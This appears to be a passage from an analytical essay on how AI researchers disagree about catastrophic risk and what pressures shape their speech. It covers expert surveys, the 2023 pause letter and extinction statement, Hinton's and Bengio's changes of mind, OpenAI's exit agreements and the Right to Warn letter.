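| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
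| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief in the answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that others overstated the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation drives to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned. This supports the honest-disagreement explanation, because the answers in each cluster are consistent with each other. Someone who believes that people will always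 be able to switch AI off, for example, has a good reason to worry less and to want AGI sooner.

The clusters describe beliefs that tend to occur together, so they don't divide the profession into two camps. Academics' average ratings for the three tool statements are all close to 3, the middle of the scale. Many people also combined beliefs from both clusters. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said people overstate those risks, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Somebody who puts the risk at 2% and often hears estimates of 50% could reasonably agree with both.

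Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people. The averages suggest that only seven of them rated the statements, because every figure in their column is a whole number divided by seven (1.86 is 13/7 and 4.71 is 33/7, for example). Most of them came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey and in which Field took part, so their near-unanimity about the off switch may reflect that programme more than the profession. The industry averages are only slightly more reliable, since about 16% of the sample worked in industry.

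### Does unfamiliarity make people unconcerned?

Field also asked how well people knew various technical terms. The abstract of his paper mistakenly states that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine the same instrumental incentives. In the paper's results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true figure is higher if any of the 63% had only heard of it.

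People who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew well or fairly well what scalable oversight was (the cleaning robot's problem of learning from few corrections), 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only 23% of the sample were in the first group, so the 15% represents about four people. People who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to disagree that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

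Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Concern could equally lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety that people who find the subject silly lack. The sample also mixed safety researchers with everyone else, and a job in safety research would produce both familiarity and concern. Field found that the most concerned people knew slightly less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work.

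An experiment can separate these possibilities, and Field included a small one. Participants read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again:

- Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which summarises fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that focuses mainly on other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid scenario of the near future
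- a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI, which served as a baseline because it mentions neither AGI nor existential risk

People were slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the warnings had much the same effect as the baseline article. Readers liked Russell's text best, although it had come only fifth of eight in Gates and Burns's test. Again, a text's popularity did not mean that it changed minds.

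Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each text. With so few readers, the average ratings for two texts would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for the difference to be statistically significant, although comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes the test somewhat more sensitive. Few people would change their minds that much after reading for less than five minutes. The experiment doesn't support the idea that a short explanation makes sceptics concerned, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

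People had far longer to consider the arguments in Gates's interviews. About 53% of those who had never heard of AI alignment called the alignment argument valid at some point, compared with about 64% of those who had heard of it. Many researchers who did not know the term could accept the argument once someone explained it, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the profession's silence. But about a third of those who already knew the term never called the argument valid, and they were unconvinced for some other reason.

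## The open letters of 2023 and the researchers who changed their minds

Two texts published ten weeks apart in 2023 owed their influence more to the people who signed them than to their arguments. The first came from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March, calls on all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the second, *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May. Its single sentence of 22 words says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

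| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Propaganda, loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control | Extinction |
| Compared with | Human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research, eugenics | Pandemics, nuclear war |
| Request | A pause of at least six months, then audits, regulators and liability rules | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
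| Probability given | None | None |
| Signatures | 27,565 by 5 May | More than 350 at release |

### Who could sign which text

The pause letter never uses the word "extinction". It first asks whether to let machines flood information channels with untruth and whether to automate away all the jobs, then whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harms of language models. Someone who worried about fake news but thought extinction far-fetched could therefore find a reason to sign.

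The demand for a pause was harder to accept, especially for anyone whose company would have to stop work. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories, though three DeepMind researchers were among the prominent signatories. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem.

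Altman and Gates both signed the statement in May, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing it required a stronger belief about the risk than signing the March letter had, but much less action, because a chief executive could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and keep training larger models. An executive's signature was therefore weak evidence of how worried he was. A signature was stronger evidence when it came from a professor who had never said such a thing in public and had to face sceptical colleagues.

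The statement is also more informative than the 2015 letter because Yann LeCun is not among its signatories, whereas both he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had signed the letter. Roose notes that LeCun had not signed the 2023 statement by the day of its release, although Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, had. Signatories presumably thought the chance of extinction was too large to ignore, but readers can't tell from the statement whether that meant 1% or 90%.

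### Brevity, comparison and famous names

Each claim added to an open letter can give people a reason not to sign. If a letter makes ten claims, and 90% of the people asked accept each one independently of the others, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) will accept all ten. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks and remedies, and that listing 30 interventions would have diluted the message. Keeping the statement short meant leaving out how AI could cause extinction, when it could happen, and what anyone should do about it.

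The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made AI risk seem less like science fiction and more like the ordinary business of governments, which already have departments for both. But the comparison adds no evidence, since nuclear weapons exist and pandemics have killed millions, while people still disagree about whether AI poses a comparable danger at all. The sentence can also easily be misread as saying that the risks are equally likely, though risks can all deserve priority without being so. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) encouraged this stronger reading with its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

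The pause letter's organisers needed a different comparison because they had to show that stopping was possible. A footnote lists human cloning and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, among technologies that society has paused. Critics could reply that human cloning was easier to pause because no company was earning billions from it.

The press release gives more space to the signatories than to the reasons for their concern. It lists people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning, and the two most cited computer scientists. Like Scott Alexander's 2015 collection, such a list cannot show how many equally eminent people would have refused. Some signatories, such as the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, are not AI experts. His signature shows that the subject had become respectable, but it is not evidence about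 what machines will do.

Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, both signed, which shows how far the profession's leaders had moved.

The Center for AI Safety presented the statement as a way to make it easier for researchers to speak up. The preamble says that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts have them. Knowledge is common when everybody has it and knows that the others have it too. The list of signatories directly addresses pluralistic ignorance, in which people who share a concern each believe they are alone. Worried researchers who read it learn that their colleagues are worried too, and they know that those colleagues have seen the same list.

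Hendrycks told Roose that many people, even AI researchers, wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced concern only in private. The NLP survey of 2022 suggests otherwise, since its respondents' average guess about their colleagues' views on catastrophe was almost exactly right. Both may be right, because Hendrycks was talking about extinction and partly about executives, but his claim was an impression rather than a measurement.

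### Why people signed the pause letter

A signature on the pause letter turned out to be a poor guide to what signatories believed. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They e-mailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 e-mails and received 37 contributions (26%). They spoke to 21 of the contributors, and the others filled in online forms.

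Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in Johannesburg, signed because the letter on average matched what he believed. He said nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up".

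They signed because of what they thought the letter would do. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist in Vancouver, believed it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since each feared losing ground if it slowed down alone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, because "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Vardi valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. James Koppel worried most about extinction and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough to stop. He would have done a lot to persuade one more person to take the risk seriously.

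Koppel was unusual among the signatories. Struckman and Kupiec found that only a few shared the letter's concern with existential risk and that many were more worried about current problems. Vardi expected phishing e-mails to become more convincing. Rosman feared that mass unemployment would leave a large part of society with no stake in its success, and Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. They shared the belief that companies were releasing systems too fast and without understanding them. Winfield called it "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things".

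The text was therefore more alarming than these signatories' own views. They endorsed claims they only partly believed because they wanted the public to pay attention, and nothing in the interviews suggests that they profited. Neither the stigma explanation nor the self-interest explanation fits this well. Counting all 27,565 signatures as support for the view that AI might replace humanity would greatly overstate that support.

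The evidence for this is limited. Struckman and Kupiec usually write "many" or "several" instead of giving numbers, and their paper was not peer-reviewed. The interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them, which guards against misquotation but also allowed them to tidy up their reasons. They spoke after weeks of public criticism of the letter, which gave them reason to emphasise their reservations. The organisers did not claim full agreement either. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, and that the other signatories first learned of it when asked to sign. The institute also admits that some people had added false names to the list. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety checked its signatories by e-mail or personal contact.

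### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He was working at Google at the time, and told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. The newspaper reported his resignation on 1 May 2023. He was also among the first people to see the extinction statement. According to Roose, Hinton said he had left Google to speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives his main reason as a wish to criticise Google itself. Hinton had rejected that interpretation on Twitter the day the news appeared, writing that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

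By his own account, Geoffrey Hinton stayed publicly silent between March and May 2023 partly because of his job. His earlier silence had more to do with timing, since he had long thought that machines smarter than people could be dangerous but had not expected them soon. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that he did not expect machines to reach human-level intelligence before 2070, though he was already gloomy about what would follow and placed himself in the "hopeless" camp. In 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so.

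Hinton gave technical reasons for the change. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models had at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He inferred that the models' learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. He also noted that thousands of identical copies of a model can learn from different data and share everything they learn at once, while people pass on knowledge slowly, through language.

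Andrew Ng's point about translation programs complicates the inference from the number of connections, because a language model may know more than a person simply from having read far more. People learn a lot from little data and models store a lot in few connections, so it isn't obvious which has the better algorithm. The argument about copies doesn't depend on the answer, and neither argument shows that a capable machine would turn on people.

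Hinton's account fits the honest-disagreement explanation well, because he named the observations that changed his mind and other people could check them. LeCun saw the same systems and remained unconvinced, so experts could draw different conclusions from them. Hinton's resignation is also limited evidence of what employees hold back. He was 75 and said his age was another reason to leave, and most researchers would have much more to lose by leaving.

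### Yoshua Bengio on why researchers look away

In 2015 Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's mild letter, but he also told *Popular Science* that journalists and some scientists were spreading a fear of AI out of all proportion to reality, and that even a machine as intelligent as a mouse was a long way off. Eight years later he helped with the pause letter. Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, announced his signature on 29 March 2023 in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it might be years or decades away. He attributed the change to the unexpectedly fast progress of systems such as ChatGPT.

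Bengio didn't think that evidence alone explained when he had changed his mind. The arguments about loss of control had been available for years, and he had known of them. In August 2023 he published an essay on his website, "Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks", about what had kept him from accepting them sooner. Most people, he argues, want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and this self-image gives them energy. A researcher who accepts that AI could be catastrophic has to consider that he may have spent his career adding to the danger. That is painful, so he tends to dismiss the thought or take comfort in any argument against it. Bengio had told the BBC in May that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

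This is a different claim from the stigma explanation, and harder to test. A researcher who hides what he thinks may reveal it in an anonymous survey. The researcher Bengio describes has persuaded himself that the risk is low, so he would sincerely report a low probability to AI Impacts, to Gates and to his own family. If there are many such people, anonymous surveys understate the risk researchers would see if their work were not at stake, and finding no gap between named and anonymous answers would not rule out this bias.

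Bengio's testimony deserves some weight because it is unflattering and he had little to gain from it. But he is recalling his earlier thinking after changing his mind. People who come to believe something important often wonder how they missed it, and they are drawn to the answer that they did not want to see it, even when weak evidence at the time would be a more accurate explanation. Bengio's doubts were reasonable in 2015, when machines could barely hold a conversation. He can't easily tell by introspection how much of his scepticism came from the evidence and how much from self-protection.

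The same psychology applies to people who are alarmed. A researcher who has warned the public about extinction, or built a career on preventing it, would find it painful to learn that the danger was small. If both sides explain away every disagreement as denial, neither learns anything about AI. A fairer test would compare people with similar knowledge and different stakes. The UCL survey's comparison of universities and companies gives Bengio's theory no support, although university researchers also build AI and their self-image may depend on it just as much.

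### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The most common objection to both texts came from researchers who study what AI is already doing. A week after the date on the pause letter, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a reply, "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks". Gebru and others argued that the pause letter, which had cited her work in support, amplified "some futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" at the expense of current problems. That June she described those promoting the idea of a rogue AI as the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies", which adds the charge that the warnings serve as advertising. In an editorial the same month, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute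 said in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised this objection before the letters were published. The expert said that the wonderful stories in books such as Bostrom's make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

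The organisers denied that people had to choose between risks. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among its concerns, and Hendrycks said that societies can manage several risks at once. But that list shows only what the institute says it cares about, and the critics were talking about the effect on everyone else's attention.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of that claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, which they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described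 its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who had just read about catastrophe should have been less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry throughout. Participants had evidently paid attention to the headlines, since one kind of concern rose, and this makes the lack of any drop in the other more convincing. The result is also hard to attribute to sympathy with the people issuing the warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes's announcement of the paper, in which she called the existential scenarios "sci-fi doom".

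The experiments provide less evidence about the critics' main complaint. A person can worry about both extinction and bias, but a parliamentary committee that devotes four of its ten yearly hearings to extinction has six left for everything else, even if every member is as worried about bias as before. Money, newspaper space and the time of the few officials who understand AI are also limited. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the finding weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

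Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, examine the institutional version of the objection. In their account of it, talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer debate towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems. Each claim needs evidence that the effect exists, that talk of extinction caused it and that efforts to address present harms suffered as a result. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. This is plausible, though it shows only that the critics had not proved their case.

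*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. This statement from one chamber doesn't show how governments divided their time between immediate and catastrophic risks. Finding that out would require counting the hearings, bills, grants and staff devoted to each kind of harm before and after the spring of 2023, and separating the effect of the letters from that of ChatGPT, which had been released to the public only months earlier.

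Some campaigners for stricter rules have come to doubt that extinction is a useful message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work partly for advocacy groups, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure. They report that in their tests on 1,063 people, messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, worked better. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also cared most about nearer harms. But the paper's advice is about which words mobilise people, and a campaigner who follows it will talk about jobs in public whether or not he worries about extinction.

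## Careers, contracts and equity as pressures on speech

Unlike Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google at 75, most researchers still depend on reviewers, funders and employers, who want different things from them. The risk also depends on what a researcher says. If she says her own employer is careless, she can lose money, colleagues and her job. She risks less by saying that AI could cause human extinction, because she accuses no particular company and several chief executives have signed a statement about that risk.

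| Pressure | Effect on talk of catastrophic risk | Effect on criticism of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review and hiring | Discourages it where colleagues find the subject speculative | Little direct effect |
| Research funding | Discourages or rewards it, depending on the funder | Discourages it if the company pays |
| Company shares | Favours whatever helps the company | Discourages it |
| Exit agreements | Little direct effect | Discourages it, sometimes for life |
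| Access to colleagues and officials | Favours moderate language | Discourages it |
| Being a known critic | Rewards alarm and makes it costly to retract | Rewards it |

The direction of each pressure follows from who pays or judges the researcher, but its strength is much harder to establish. The funding is large enough to matter. Bowman (2021) noted in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that one foundation alone had given more than $200 million for research into catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

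### What senior scientists said about their incentives

For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams of the University of Warwick interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half of them in AI and the rest in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their field, and four-fifths worked in the United States. Nathan and Hyams recruited them through their own contacts and those contacts' suggestions, then looked for others to fill gaps. They do not claim that the sample is representative. They asked interviewees about the governance of catastrophic risk, not about whether they felt free to speak, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about candour.

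They sorted what they heard into four themes. The "engineering mindset" is such a strong interest in understanding and building things that it crowds out interest in policy. One senior AI researcher said he would prefer a world where he did not have to think about governance at all, because he found it "boring and distressing". A microbiologist thought that most scientists "keep their heads down and just do the work" and have no opinion on the matter. None of the three explanations tested so far covers these people, because they aren't hiding or exaggerating a belief and may never have formed one. They resemble the AI Impacts respondents who had hardly thought about the subject before taking the survey.

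Nathan and Hyams discuss how scientists regulate themselves, which they call "self-government". One interviewee said that in AI this was "the only thing that seems to be happening", and that most people who work on making AI more capable would oppose any governance of their research. Another worried about putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop". Hardly any interviewees suggested that the people who would have to live with a technology should help govern it.

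The theme of "pure incentives" is closest to the stigma and self-interest explanations. Interviewees mostly attributed their colleagues' behaviour to money. Technical work pays best, and one interviewee described a "brain drain" of technically trained people who become interested in policy in Washington, then return to California for the salaries. Interviewees were more content with universities. One argued that funders keep scientists honest because people who ignore the rules don't get grants. A senior academic who also developed AI in the private sector hesitated when the interviewer pressed him on what could be done now, then suggested regulating big technology companies but did not suggest any changes to academic careers.

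The interviewees did not complain that academic careers had silenced them. But most were senior people whom academia had rewarded, and a doctoral student might have answered differently. A couple of the interviewees thought younger researchers were more concerned about catastrophe.

The last theme, "norms and persuasion", covers moral conviction and academic fashion. The senior researcher who found governance distressing called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work "very interesting", but said that most of the people doing it were not AI researchers and that only a "small minority" took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. Judging by AI Impacts' surveys, he may have underestimated how many of his colleagues did, although someone can give extinction a 5% chance without taking the arguments very seriously.

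Interviewees with views on policy tended to present themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Nathan and Hyams see two possible reasons and warn against choosing between them without further research. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another (pluralistic ignorance), or the colleagues may really be indifferent and the study attracted the few scientists who aren't.

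Nathan and Hyams noticed that interviewees often criticised a neighbouring field instead of their own. For example, a researcher who knew the safety rules for making DNA to order was amazed that protein design had none. Nathan and Hyams worry that, as a result, the people with the most influence over a technology show the least interest in governing it. Professional standing may contribute, because a scientist's papers and grant applications usually go to reviewers in her own field, so she can criticise a neighbouring field with little risk to her career.

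### Understating what present systems can do

Peer review can also affect how researchers describe existing systems, and people who think those systems are weak have little reason to fear later ones. Bowman, then at New York University, argued that researchers in natural language processing often make the best systems sound less capable than they are, which he called underclaiming.

Bowman's clearest example is a 2017 paper by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled the best programs of the day but not people. The best program they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the altered test. A 2019 program scored 69, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described current systems. Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models. None examined a model released after the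 summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design scored 96%.

Bowman thinks researchers stress failures because they are reacting to hype, because careful analysis takes time, and because reviewers police exaggerated successes more strictly than exaggerated failures. He does not say that they do it to help their careers, but he does mention two incentives. Analysts have a reason to keep using older models, on which they know they can reproduce an effect. Researchers who worry about biased or harmful systems may also emphasise those systems' limits to discourage companies from using them.

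Reviewers' uneven treatment of the two errors could still affect careers. Claiming too much risks rejection in a way that claiming too little usually doesn't, so careful authors will tend to understate. Brysse and colleagues found the same imbalance among climate scientists. It can occur without any stigma about extinction in particular and without anyone hiding a belief. A researcher who reads a literature full of outdated failures may sincerely conclude that dangerous systems are far away.

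Bowman thought that deliberate underclaiming would backfire. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust a researcher who says the system understands nothing, and will then ignore her when she correctly says that it discriminates. He considered none of the arguments for catastrophic risk conclusive and did not ask readers to accept them. The field needs an accurate picture of its progress to prepare if the fears are justified, and that picture would help to correct them if they are unfounded.

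His evidence, all of which predates ChatGPT, shows that underclaiming happened, but not how common it was compared with hype. He thought hype was worst in company publicity and the media. He picked his main examples because they illustrated the problem, and his random sample contained only ten papers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff at frontier companies have a more direct financial reason for caution, because much of their pay is equity, a share of the company that they must work there long enough to earn. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* lists the prospect of equity worth millions of dollars among their reasons for preferring the company he was building.

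Owning shares in a company is normally a weak reason to keep quiet about it. If a former employee holds $2 million in equity and writes a critical article that lowers the company's value by 1%, which would be a very large effect for one article, she loses $20,000. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, she could lose the whole $2 million.

The journalist Kelsey Piper disclosed the terms of OpenAI's agreement for departing employees in Vox on 17 May 2024. Willison (2024) quotes her report that the agreement forbade former employees ever to criticise OpenAI, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a violation. Employees who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the following weeks, reproduces some of the wording. The employee promised to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or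 derogatory statements" in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which could cover true statements as well as false ones, and accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

Vox then obtained the company's documents, which gave employees 60 days to sign or lose their equity. In two cases, OpenAI sent papers that expired after seven days. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, the company told him instead that he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could usually sell their equity only when it arranged a sale, so someone excluded from these sales might hold equity worth millions and be unable to sell any of it.

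Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, so he apparently didn't lose his. He could not have known that when he refused, so his decision is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

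Kokotajlo then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and *Time* named him to its 2024 list of influential people in the field. According to Alexander, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Someone in his position would now find it awkward to say the danger was small, since his work and reputation depend on the warning. But these rewards came later and were uncertain, so they poorly explain why he gave up a secure claim to $2 million. The same applies to Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026.

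OpenAI backed down within a week. On 18 May Altman wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo reported that the leaked documents suggested otherwise, because Altman and other executives had signed papers that made equity conditional in this way. His signature shows that he could have known about the provision, but executives don't always read every clause they sign.

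On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered "a majority" of past employees, so some may have remained bound.

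### How much silence the agreements caused

The contracts prove that OpenAI put financial pressure on departing staff, but measuring how much criticism this prevented would require knowing what those people would otherwise have said. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the contracts, of whom only five had publicly reported being released from them. The estimate is based on an incomplete list of former employees, not a count of contracts.

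One former employee suggested in the comments why so few people had reported being released. OpenAI had released this person from the promise not to criticise the company, but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. The commenter had to ask permission to mention it and supposed that others might be silent for the same reason. A former employee who said nothing might therefore have had no criticism to make, been bound by the promise not to criticise, or been free to criticise OpenAI but not to disclose the agreement or the release.

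Another commenter, evidently Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had signed the agreement and could not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. But she also wrote that many researchers and company employees, including herself, had "felt restricted from honestly sharing their criticisms of labs" outside a small circle. In her experience, three things mattered most:

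- Confidentiality agreements, which cover anything an employee saw inside the company. A ban on disparagement adds something only when the criticism rests on public information.
- Informal power. A company can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for her friends who still work there.
- The wish to be a neutral expert and not an advocate.

This is one person's ranking, but she had signed the agreement and still said that she held back. Her ranking suggests that ending the threat to equity removed the most shocking pressure but left more important ones in place.

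The wish to look neutral is especially strong in government. The post's list of possible signers of the agreement included people at the American and British AI safety institutes, and its authors doubted that people could regulate a company they were forbidden to criticise. A commenter replied that officials already have a good reason not to disparage companies, since doing so would make them look partisan, so the agreement might add little. Others thought a hidden financial incentive was serious even if it seldom affected anything.

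The agreements also restricted criticism of OpenAI, not talk about the dangers of AI. Paul Christiano, who left the company in 2021 and was on the list of possible signers, still published his high estimate of the risk in 2023. Such contracts are therefore less likely to affect estimates like his than accounts of how carefully OpenAI tests its models. But criticism of a company can't be entirely separated from talk about the danger, because some of the best evidence about the danger is what happens inside the companies.

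Former employees have since criticised OpenAI more openly. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. The old terms might have prevented such criticism. But Markov had gone to work for Anthropic, a competitor, and the lawsuit gave all twelve a new occasion to speak.

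### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's memo, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The risks they listed ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

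The signatories asked the companies not to ban or punish criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. They also asked for a culture in which staff could raise such concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

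| Signatories | By name | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. Only one of the five current employees did, compared with six of the eight former ones. With such small numbers, this difference could be due to chance. If the seven had been picked at random, they would have included at most one current employee about 9% of the time. But one would expect this pattern if people feared their employer, and the signatories wrote that some of them feared retaliation.

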